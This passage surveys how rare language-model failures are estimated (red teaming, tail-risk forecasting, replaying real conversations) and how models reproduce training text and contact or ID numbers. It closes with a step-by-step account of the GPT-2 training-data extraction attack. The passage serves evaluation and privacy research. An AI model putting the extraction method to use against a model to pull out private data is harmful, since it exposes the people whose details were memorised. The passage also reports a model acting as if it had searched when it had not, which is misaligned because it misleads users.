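where $D(x)$ is the share of prompts that are $x$, and $p(x)$ is the probability that the model's reply to $x$ is a failure. Red teaming shifts $D$ towards prompts with a high $p$. Neither 3.7% nor 40% says how often the chatbot would offend its users, because users have a $D$ of their own.

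One reply per prompt also reveals little about $p(x)$. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 plainly harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, a difference between the models that one greedy reply per request did not show.

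Rare false alarms could inflate these figures. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless. False alarms probably don't explain the whole result, because the same procedure found harmful replies from another model, Olmo-3-7B, for only 18% of the requests. The judge's false alarm rate on Olmo's replies must therefore have been well below one in 10,000, although it could have been higher for other models.

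The wording of a request also affects how likely a model is to give a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A test that uses only one wording of each request can easily miss a failure that an ordinary user would meet by phrasing the request differently.

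### What a clean test can rule out

If a failure has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent tests, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million replies. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give the same bound for their sample of about 100,000 conversations, in which a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take 3 million clean tests.

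The bound holds only if the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$. The tests must also be independent. A thousand small variations on 20 prompts may provide little more evidence than the 20 prompts alone. The result applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Perez and colleagues note that a clean result from their own method is evidence of low risk only on the distribution of questions that the second model writes.

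### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion users running AI agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. Nobody can run 3 billion tests before every release, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the risk from much smaller samples.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from $p(x)$, which they call the elicitation probability. A prompt that has never caused a failure can still have a small $p(x)$, and the highest values in a sample contain information about the higher values that a larger sample would include. The researchers convert each probability into a score:

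$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

They then take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line,

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a line like this for many distributions. The riskiest of $n$ prompts should be about as risky as the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the forecast:

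$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

Suppose the line fitted to 1,000 prompts gives an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ for the riskiest prompt in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for the riskiest in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then halves the exponent. The forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$, or one time in ten, for the riskiest in 100,000, even though the test showed no visible failures.

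Moderate risks can also add up without any single prompt being very risky. If each prompt gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr)$$

For 10,000 prompts with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 each, this comes to 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes a single run of the target model. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

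The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It was also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance.

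A fixed sentence is a crude stand-in for harm because a model can give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way to estimate $p(x)$ for whole replies. They make an unsafe copy of the model by changing its internal activity so that it refuses less often. They then sample $k$ replies from the copy and correct for the change:

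$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}h(y_i)\,\frac{p_m(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $h(y_i)$ is 1 if reply $y_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, $p_m$ is the probability that the original model would write it, and $q$ is the probability that the copy would. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 of the copy's replies, whereas 500 replies from the original model would usually contain no failures.

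The method requires access to the model's parameters. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without an unsafe copy, and repeatedly shift their effort to unfinished replies that look likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that better estimates of single probabilities could make Jones and colleagues' forecasts more precise.

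Better estimates can't correct a forecast whose assumptions are wrong. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two such assumptions, that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the small sample includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. In one of the paper's experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were of an especially dangerous kind. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, in which case no line drawn through its results could reveal the danger. A deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

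That experiment was designed to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment was only eight times the size of the sample.

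The prompts may explain the difference from Jones and colleagues' results. For each substance, one model wrote all the prompts from the same instruction, so they were probably more alike than messages from real users. Jones and colleagues also drew the sample and the simulated deployment from the same source, and never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. They didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour, as attackers do when an attempt fails.

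### Chosen prompts and ordinary use

Some researchers doubt that prompts selected for difficulty reveal much about everyday behaviour. The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI, which can compare its tests with real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at "challenging prompts", which had made earlier models misbehave in real conversations.

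| Kind of output | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

*Results for GPT-5.4, from Williams and colleagues.*

Violent content was more than twice as common as sexual content in the test but only about an eighth as common in real use. Test results could also be misleading about changes between models. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failures involving non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero on the challenging prompts but only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 in real use.

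Williams and colleagues propose replaying ordinary conversations instead. They take conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. In 13 cases, the rate of a failure changed by at least half between one model and the next. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. The advantage was smaller when they included minor changes, with replay correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

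For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations predicted failure rates no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, but the measured rate was 35.2. An automated grader produced both the forecasts and the measured rates, so the two can agree because they share the same error. At ten failures per 100,000, a false positive rate of 0.01% could account for all of them.

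Outsiders can't see OpenAI's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates, but they were much less accurate for faults involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in such old chats.

The case for chosen prompts is strongest when failures are rare and severe. Williams and colleagues accept that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Malicious users also choose their prompts, so an adversarial test may resemble deliberate misuse more closely than a random sample of chats does. However, Jones and colleagues warn that optimising a prompt can uncover failures too rare to matter and still miss others. OpenAI uses both approaches, and its paper *Predicting model behavior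 before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the simulation as a complement to red teaming.

The two kinds of test sometimes agree closely. Sheahan and Carroll had a language model look for any misconduct in replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and ranked models from several companies by the results. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Anthropic's Petri. Ranking those eleven by their Petri scores puts 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

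This could mean that the same general tendency produces both everyday and serious faults. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. If so, the agreement would be weak evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour. They don't know which explanation is right. One way to find out would be to compare the rankings on Petri's most serious scenarios alone.

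## Training text and contact details in answers to ordinary questions

When Perez and colleagues tested the Gopher chatbot for offensive language, some of its replies to their 500,000 questions also contained passages from its training data, although they had not designed the questions to extract it. A user only chatting with a model can therefore receive copied text without knowing it.

### Thirteen words in a row

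The researchers counted a reply as copied if it contained 13 consecutive words that also appeared in a training document, ignoring capital letters and any punctuation missing from the document. They found 1,709 such replies, or about one in 290.

Only 106 of these replies answered questions that asked for a quotation, such as the chatbot's favourite inspirational saying. The chatbot put quotation marks around the copied words in 393 replies and left them out of the other 1,316, more than three quarters of the total. In one case it listed books that had influenced it, in words that matched somebody's list of favourites in a blog post. Perez and colleagues call this impersonation and potentially plagiarism. The list was mostly famous titles and their authors' names, though, so the main evidence of copying is that they came in the same order.

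In 821 cases the 13-word phrase occurred exactly once in the training data. Perez and colleagues infer that any training text could leak. But most 13-word phrases in a large collection of documents occur only once, so even if they account for half of the leaks, each of them is far less likely to appear than a phrase with hundreds of copies. A model can also produce a predictable phrase without having learned it from a particular document, so a 13-word match doesn't prove memorisation. Stock phrases usually occur more than once, though, so predictability is less likely to explain the 821 cases.

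The researchers found the source documents for some of these phrases by searching for the phrases on Google. Someone without access to the training data could do the same, and would then have good reason to think that it included those documents.

Perez and colleagues suggest giving a standard reply whenever a user asks for a quotation, and generating a new reply whenever the first one contains quotation marks. Together, the two rules would catch at most 499 of the 1,709 leaks, and fewer if some replies fell under both. To catch the rest, a developer would have to compare each reply with the training data before sending it. The developer could then replace a matching reply or, if the source was public, add a citation.

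### An offensive joke and its 546 copies

Some of the offensive replies were copied too. To see what the chatbot's failures had in common, Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases most likely to appear in replies that their classifier judged offensive, including "this joke". When asked what it had recently learned that it was proud of, the chatbot said it was getting better at humour and told a joke about a dyslexic man who walks into a bra. That joke occurs 546 times in the training data. In another reply, the joke's subject was also agnostic and insomniac, apparently because the chatbot had mixed in a second well-known joke.

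A developer who knows where the joke came from can delete the copies before training the next model. The chatbot also told users "you're an idiot", but that insult is so common that deleting particular documents would probably achieve little. For such cases, Perez and colleagues suggest blocking the insulting word when the model generates text.

The 13-word test could easily have missed this recitation. The joke about the man is only seven words long, so it would count only if the words around it also matched a training document. A shorter minimum would catch more jokes and slogans, but it would also flag many everyday phrases that a model can produce without copying. Phone numbers are even shorter and need a different kind of test.

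### Phone numbers, email addresses and social security numbers

Perez and colleagues had Gopher write 100,000 questions asking for a person's phone number, and as many again for email addresses, US social security numbers and home addresses. They then searched the chatbot's replies for text in the right format and checked whether each match appeared in the training data.

| Detail | Replies containing one | Different details | Found in training data | Found there exactly once |
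|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 | 72 |
| Email address | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 | 130 |
| Social security number | 1,006 | 825 | 32 | – |

*Contact and identity details in replies to 100,000 questions of each type, from Perez and colleagues, who don't report single occurrences for social security numbers.*

Most of the details were absent from the training data, which contained about 17% of the different phone numbers, 13% of the email addresses and 4% of the social security numbers. The chatbot could produce the right format far more often than it could reproduce a particular example, and some of the details were obviously invented, such as the address gopher@gopher.ai.

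Only one reply contained a home address, "1234 main street", which looks made up. The researchers concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out valid home addresses. But their search pattern was a number followed by a name from a list of 20,000 cities, so it could have missed an address that named only a street.

Chance can't explain most of the matching phone numbers. There are about 6.4 billion ten-digit numbers in the North American format. If the training data contained 100 million of them, which is probably a generous assumption, 2,790 random numbers would produce about 44 matches, far fewer than the 479 found. But 44 is not so far below 72, the number of matches that occurred exactly once in the training data. Some of those 72 could be invented numbers that also happened to be on a web page, especially since a model is likely to generate numbers with area codes that exist.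 The 72 include real mobile numbers, so this uncertainty affects the cases that matter most for privacy.

About 200 of the 479 phone numbers belonged to helplines for suicide prevention, poison control, government agencies and businesses. The chatbot sometimes gave a number for the right purpose when it occurred more than 1,000 times in the training data. It almost always misused numbers that occurred fewer than 100 times, for example by giving a hospital's number as its own. One likely reason is that a model needs fewer examples to learn a string of digits than to learn whose number it is.

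Perez and colleagues recommend blocking phone numbers that are rare in the training data. The rule should also cover numbers that don't occur there at all. A filter that only used a list of rare numbers from the training data would let through the other 2,311 numbers the chatbot produced.

### Why real and invented details need different checks

Whether a model copied a detail is a separate question from whether the detail is true. A tester can search the training data to establish that a model copied a phone number, but needs a directory, the business's own website or a call to the number to establish that it belongs to the person or business the model named. Of the 32 social security numbers that occurred in Gopher's training data, 31 appeared to be fake, such as 123-45-6789. Even if the model copied these, it exposed nobody. The hospital's number was real, but the chatbot still misled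 anyone who believed the number was the chatbot's own.

Ganguli and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they analysed their red-team conversations. They mapped the conversations, placing similar ones close together, and labelled the groups by hand. One group contained 916 attacks seeking personal details. The researchers used a pattern-matching program to find possible addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers, then read a sample of the results. Some of the addresses the assistant gave were neither real nor accurate. In one published example, they established that the address matched no physical location and found no public link between it and the name the assistant had given.

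They found social security and driving licence numbers much harder to verify, because no public directory lists them and a tester can't properly ask a stranger to confirm one. So before releasing the dataset, the researchers removed every conversation their program had flagged, whether or not the details were real. This was sensible, but it means nobody can use the public dataset to calculate how often the assistant gave out real details. The 916 is also a count of attempts, and some of the personal details in the conversations came from the workers themselves.

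A model that gives a nonexistent address may have memorised it, because novels, sample forms and software manuals contain many fictional addresses. A social security number that the model invents can also belong to a real person. Fewer than 900 million numbers are possible, and the US has well over 300 million residents, most of whom have one, so a validly formatted number chosen at random has roughly a one in three chance of belonging to a living person. The number alone reveals little about that person, but a chatbot that attaches it to somebody's name gives the user a reason to misuse it.

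### The harm a wrong number can do

It makes little difference to the person who answers the phone whether a model memorised the number, invented it or found it on a faulty web page. Perez and colleagues point out that calls to the wrong helpline also delay people who need that helpline.

Wrong contact details can also harm the users who trust the chatbot. Pérez Colomé gives examples from the case of Fernando, the Spanish engineer whose number chatbots gave out for several businesses. One woman, who had waited eight days for an order from an online pharmacy and wanted her money back, sent her complaint to Fernando, who could do nothing about it. Another woman, apparently misdirected in the same way, asked him about prices for a gynaecological laser treatment, which revealed her private enquiry to a stranger along with her name and photograph.

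Other people besides Fernando have been affected. Gizmodo (2026) summarises Eileen Guo's MIT Technology Review report, which includes the case of a software developer in Israel who began receiving customer-service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), Guo also covered research by Yael Eiger and two collaborators into how people can use chatbots to find personal information about others. These cases show that the harm occurs in ordinary use, but complaints can't establish how often, and most people who receive a single wrong call never find out that a chatbot caused it.

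### Copying in everyday writing tasks

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured the copying of ordinary prose more systematically in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 harmless prompts for stories, letters, essays, reviews, tutorials and similar texts. They call this copying "non-adversarial reproduction" because the user isn't trying to extract anything.

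The companies don't disclose their training data, so the researchers compared the output with 10 terabytes of public web text collected up to March 2022. They looked for exact matches of at least 50 characters, or about nine words, and discounted anything the model had repeated from the prompt. They then calculated the share of each text that lay inside these matches. The average ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations from two public collections, mostly with older models.

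These percentages are much higher than the one in 290 for Gopher's chatbot, but Aerni and colleagues report the share of the text that matched, while Perez and colleagues report the share of replies that contained a match. An essay or tutorial also offers many more chances of a match than a brief chat reply.

A 50-character match can arise without memorisation. One matching string was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which two people could easily write independently. Others were more distinctive, such as a fragment about the frequency of microwaves that appears on only a few web pages. Aerni and colleagues accept that their percentages include both stock phrases and memorised text, and that no clear line separates the two.

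The researchers made two comparisons to find out how much of the overlap with web text is due to chance. In the first, they asked models for news articles about real events from before and after the end of their training data. The models couldn't have memorised reports of the later events, yet their articles still overlapped with text on the web. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that memorisation contributes a good deal. Part of the difference may come from names and job titles, because the older web pages would contain them only for the earlier events.

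The second comparison was with human writers, who had answered the same kinds of prompt on Reddit or reviewed the same films on IMDb. The median overlap was zero for people in all three kinds of writing and as high as 7.5% for the models. The average for human film reviews, however, exceeded 7%, which the researchers traced to plagiarism. Of 135 human reviews that overlapped with the web by at least 80%, 122 were copies of earlier reviews. The comparison may also understate how much people repeat existing text, since a single spelling mistake breaks an exact match and Reddit posts are seldom proofread.

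Long matches are better evidence of memorisation, and they were rare. Almost every text contained a matching string of 30 characters, but only about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters and about 0.01% one of 1,000. A service that received a million such requests a day would still produce about 100 texts with a match that long. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server.

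Factual and explanatory writing overlapped with the web at least three times as much as creative writing, and the overlap averaged over 27% for encyclopedia articles. The models were especially prone to copying code. It appeared in six of the nine longest matches examined, although none of the prompts had been written as a coding task. Some of it was standard code that programmers write in the same way, but other examples included variable names and comments that were unlikely to match by accident. The models also repeated real quotations from news interviews, sometimes attributing them to the wrong speaker or to no one.

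Users can reduce the copying by asking for original text. When Aerni and colleagues added an instruction not to reproduce existing text, the average overlap for Meta's Llama 3.1 models fell from around 16% to around 6%. The instruction also shortened the longest copies, but models still occasionally reproduced 600 to 700 characters word for word. Users can't easily spot such a passage because it looks like the rest of the answer.

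## Extracting training text from GPT-2, step by step

The copied passages described so far appeared in answers to ordinary questions and requests. Carlini and colleagues searched for copied text deliberately by having GPT-2 generate 600,000 texts and using automatic scores to pick out the ones most likely to be copied. They confirmed that 604 of these contained passages from the training data.

GPT-2 was a suitable target because its training data came from public web pages, so extracting a passage would not reveal a secret. OpenAI had also not released the full training set, WebText, so the researchers could not accidentally design the attack around data they had already seen.

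### The belief that only overfitted models leak

A model can memorise individual passages without overfitting. Before this attack, many researchers expected GPT-2 to leak almost nothing because it showed so little overfitting. An overfitted model leaks because it gives its training texts a visibly higher probability than new ones, and many earlier attacks exploited that difference.

The belief also affected the debate about copyright. Wallace and colleagues quote two responses to the US patent office's request for comments on AI and intellectual property. The Electronic Frontier Foundation expected the copying from any given work to be "at most, de minimis", meaning too slight to matter in law. OpenAI wrote that well-constructed systems "generally do not regenerate, in any nontrivial portion, unaltered data" from a particular work. Both argued that training on copyrighted works is fair use.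 Wallace and colleagues accept that there are other arguments for fair use, but they think evidence of copying weakens the case.

### Secrets planted in small models

Some evidence against the belief already existed. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to about 5 MB of financial news and trained a small model on the result. It had about 600,000 parameters and predicted one character at a time. The researchers stopped training when the loss on held-out text was at its lowest. When they gave the model the sentence up to "078-", greedy decoding produced the remaining digits.

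To measure this kind of memorisation, they planted random strings, which they called canaries, and compared each one with all the strings they could have planted instead. A canary's exposure is

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

where $|R|$ is the number of possible strings and the rank is the canary's position when the model's probabilities put them in order, with the most probable first. For a nine-digit number, $|R|$ is a billion and the highest possible exposure is about 30. A canary the model had not memorised at all would typically land near the middle of the list, with an exposure of about 1.

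In one test the canary was "The random number is 281265017", and the model ranked it as the most probable of a billion candidates. The second most probable differed by one digit and was about 15 times less probable. Greedy decoding from "The random number is" would still have missed the canary, because the most probable first digit was 0. The researchers wrote a search program that keeps many partial strings and always extends the most probable one. It found a fully memorised nine-digit canary after about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

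Overfitting could not explain these results. In a model trained on a small part of the data, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the loss on held-out text was lowest and before the model began to overfit. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, did not prevent extraction. Differentially private training prevented it by reducing exposure from 31 to below 4, but made the model somewhat less accurate.

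The method also worked on secrets that nobody had planted. Carlini, Liu and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, an energy company whose correspondence a US regulator had published, and extracted three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they tested. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails, memorised much less. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times into its training data reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for extraction. Smart Compose had trained on a billion sequences, so a sceptic could still argue that large datasets protect the texts within them.

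These tests also required the researchers to know the format of the secret, but nobody could list in advance what GPT-2 might have memorised from 8 million web pages.

### Extractable strings and k-eidetic memorisation

For GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues needed a definition that they could test from outside the model. They call a string $s$ extractable if there is a prefix $c$ for which

$$s=\arg\max_{s':\,|s'|=N}\Pr(s'\mid c)$$

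This means that the model assigns $s$ a higher probability after that prefix than any other string $s'$ of length $N$. There are about $10^{1203}$ possible strings of 256 tokens, too many to check, so in practice the researchers accept whatever an ordinary decoding method produces.

An extractable string is k-eidetic memorised if it also appears in at most $k$ training documents:

$$|\{x\in X:\ s\subseteq x\}|\le k$$

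Here $X$ is the training set and each $x$ is one document, which for GPT-2 means one web page. "Eidetic" refers to photographic memory, the ability to recall something after seeing it once. The comparison is loose because $k$ counts the pages that contain a string, not the times it occurs, so a string that appears 300 times on a single page still has a $k$ of 1.

Memorisation is generally more worrying when $k$ is low. Memorising a common software licence, which appears on thousands of pages, harms nobody, while a private person's fax number may appear on only one or two. But $k$ also depends on how much text the tester includes. An entire page can have a $k$ of 1 even if every sentence on it is common elsewhere, because no other page contains those sentences in the same order.

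The definition also covers predictable strings. The numbers from 48,173 to 48,190 might appear in sequence on only one page in WebText, but a model that has learned to count could produce them without having been trained on that page. The sequence would then be 1-eidetic memorised, but not memorised in the narrower sense used here.

### Generating 600,000 samples

The attack assumes that the attacker can enter prompts, see the output and obtain the probability of any text, but cannot inspect the model's parameters. The researchers used the largest version of GPT-2 to generate three sets of 200,000 samples. Each sample was 256 tokens long, or about 200 words.

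For the first set, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and used top-k sampling with k = 40. This produces text that is probable from the first word, so the same passages kept coming up. Several hundred samples were copies of the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site.

The second set used a temperature that started at 10 and fell to 1 over the first 20 tokens. In the earlier example of "Mary had a little", a temperature of 10 would reduce the probability of "lamb" from 80% to 30% and raise that of "wombat" from 4% to 22%. The high starting temperature therefore made the samples begin in many different ways. Lowering it to 1 gave the model a much better chance of continuing any memorised passage it had started.

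For the third set, the researchers prompted GPT-2 with 5 to 10 tokens from a web page and then used top-k sampling as before. The prompts came from 50 MB of text in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. GPT-2's training data, WebText, consists of pages linked from Reddit, so prompts from pages chosen in a different way were less likely to be in it. Some overlap was still possible, but each prompt gave the model at most ten tokens of a page.

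### Why low perplexity is not enough

The three sets contain about 154 million tokens, far too many to check by hand. The researchers first tried sorting the samples generated from the empty prompt by perplexity, since a memorised passage should have low perplexity. They found the complete MIT licence, a standard text attached to free software, the Vaughn Live guidelines, and the email addresses or Twitter names of some popular people. All of this had probably appeared many times in the training data.

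Most of the false alarms were repetitive text, like the earlier "I love you" sample. Low perplexity can therefore mean that the model has memorised a rare page, or that the text is common or repetitive.

A reference model helps to separate these cases. If the text is easy to predict in general, a second model should find it easy too. If GPT-2 has memorised a rare page, the second model should find it much harder. Carlini and colleagues compared the largest GPT-2 with the smallest and second-smallest versions, called Small and Medium. All three had the same training data, but the researchers expected the smaller models to have memorised less of it. Written so that a high value suggests memorisation, the score for a text $x$ is

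$$r_{\text{small}}(x)=\frac{\log \mathcal{P}_{\text{small}}(x)}{\log \mathcal{P}_{\text{large}}(x)}$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the perplexity under each model.

The reference doesn't have to be a language model. The compression program zlib shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrences, so repetitive text shrinks to almost nothing. If $z(x)$ is the size of the compressed text in bits, the score is

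$$r_{\text{zlib}}(x)=\frac{z(x)}{\log \mathcal{P}_{\text{large}}(x)}$$

A longer text usually has a larger $z(x)$, but that hardly matters here because every sample has 256 tokens.

Suppose one sample repeats "I love you." 64 times and another is a memorised page of contact details. The large model gives them perplexities of 1.2 and 1.3, so sorting by perplexity puts the repetitive sample first. The small model also finds the repetition easy, with a perplexity of 1.25, but its perplexity on the contact page is 12. The scores are then

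$$\frac{\ln 1.25}{\ln 1.2}=\frac{0.223}{0.182}=1.2,\qquad \frac{\ln 12}{\ln 1.3}=\frac{2.485}{0.262}=9.5$$

and the contact page comes out well ahead. Compression gives the same order, as the table shows. It also includes a common software licence.

| Sample | Perplexity, large | Perplexity, Small | Compressed size | Small score | zlib score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you." 64 times | 1.20 | 1.25 | 200 bits | 1.2 | 1,100 |
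| Memorised contact page | 1.30 | 12 | 4,000 bits | 9.5 | 15,200 |
| Common software licence | 1.10 | 1.15 | 3,500 bits | 1.5 | 36,700 |

*Invented figures for three samples of 256 tokens.*

The licence gets a low score with the small model, which was trained on thousands of copies of it and predicts it easily. But it gets the highest score of the three with zlib, which has no training data and compresses it like any other English prose. Zlib might be enough for someone looking for any copied text, but the small model is better for finding rare text.

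Neither reference is ideal. In his account of the attack, Carlini compares two equally accurate models, so a large difference between them suggests memorisation. GPT-2 Small is less accurate than the largest GPT-2, so a high score can also mean that the larger model is better at predicting that kind of text. This is one reason the researchers had to check the results.

Two further scores use only the large model. The lowercase score compares a sample's perplexity with that of the same text in lowercase. If the model has memorised a headline with a particular pattern of capitals, the change should make the text much harder to predict. The window score is the lowest average perplexity over any 50 consecutive tokens. It can find a short copied passage even when the new text around it raises the perplexity of the whole sample.

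### Choosing and checking 1,800 samples

The researchers ranked each set by raw perplexity and by each of the five other scores, which gave six rankings per set, or 18 in all. They chose 100 samples from the top 1,000 in each ranking, favouring those near the top. The share of their choices from the first $j$ places was $\sqrt{j/1000}$, so half came from the top 250.

A program removed near-duplicates as they chose. It broke each sample into trigrams, which are runs of three consecutive words, and treated sample $s_1$ as a duplicate of $s_2$ if

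$$|\mathrm{tri}(s_1)\cap\mathrm{tri}(s_2)|\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\mathrm{tri}(s_1)|$$

Here $\mathrm{tri}(s)$ is the collection of trigrams in $s$, counting repeats. A 200-word sample has 198 trigrams, so sharing 99 of them with another sample was enough to rule it out. Without this step, copies of the Vaughn Live guidelines alone could have filled many of the places.

One of four researchers then examined each sample and searched for parts of it on Google. They counted a sample as memorised if a "non-trivial" part of it matched a web page exactly. Each researcher had to judge alone what was non-trivial.

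A web page was not necessarily in WebText, so the researchers sent all 1,800 samples to OpenAI. OpenAI searched the training data for the trigrams in each suspected copy and confirmed the copy if all of them occurred close together. This method allowed for small differences in how the text was split into tokens, but it could produce some false matches. It also could not find copies the researchers had overlooked. For some strings, OpenAI also counted the exact number of occurrences.

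### How well each combination worked

| Score | Web prompt | Empty prompt | Decaying temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 67 | 59 | 46 |
| Lowercase | 60 | 53 | 22 |
| Small | 58 | 41 | 42 |
| Window | 58 | 33 | 28 |
| Medium | 45 | 38 | 33 |
| Perplexity | 39 | 9 | 3 |
| Different samples | 273 | 191 | 140 |

*Memorised samples among the 100 examined for each combination, from Carlini and colleagues. The last row counts a sample once even if several scores found it.*

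The last row adds up to 604, or 33.5% of 1,800. Because some samples appeared under several scores, the 18 results add up to a higher total, 734, so about 41% of all the choices were memorised.

Web prompts worked best with every score, and zlib worked best with every way of generating text. Together they reached 67%. Raw perplexity was the weakest score each time, finding only 3 copies with the decaying temperature, 9 with the empty prompt and 39 with web prompts.

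The scores rank differently if finding rare text matters more than the total number of copies found. The copies found with the zlib score were often common text, such as licences and news headlines, and included only one random-looking string. The Small and Medium scores found 13 and 10 such strings. This agrees with the licence example and means that the 67% is a poor guide to how well the attack finds private information.

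### What GPT-2 had copied

News was the largest category, with 109 samples, followed by log files and error reports with 79. Licences or similar notices appeared in 54 samples, and lists of things such as games or countries also appeared in 54. There were 31 samples of source code and 25 of religious text. Some samples belonged to more than one category. Names of individuals appeared in 46 samples outside the news category, and contact details appeared in 32 samples, including those of Peter W.

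The best evidence of copying often came from oddities in the text. Several samples were lists of headlines from The Hill, an American news website, in the same unusual format. One began with "TrumpJesuit", where two headlines had run together, and Carlini and colleagues found that string in no other context on the web. A model could compose a plausible headline itself, but it is very unlikely to make the same formatting error independently.

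Random strings are equally convincing evidence of memorisation. The researchers found 21 number sequences with at least 50 bits of entropy, which means at least $2^{50}$ possibilities, or about a quadrillion. One was a 128-bit identifier of the kind that software generates to label a file or record. It appeared in three documents on the web and only one in WebText. OpenAI's counts showed that nine other random strings each occurred in a single training document, between 10 and 311 times. This repetition helps to explain how a model could memorise them.

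Other samples were probably copied, but the researchers could not trace them. They left out some working web addresses for this reason. GPT-2 also produced a long string in base-64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. It decoded to what looks like the location of an image file, but the researchers never found the string's source. Some pages had disappeared from the web since OpenAI collected them and survived only in Google's cache. Without the cached copies, a web search would have missed the matches to these pages.

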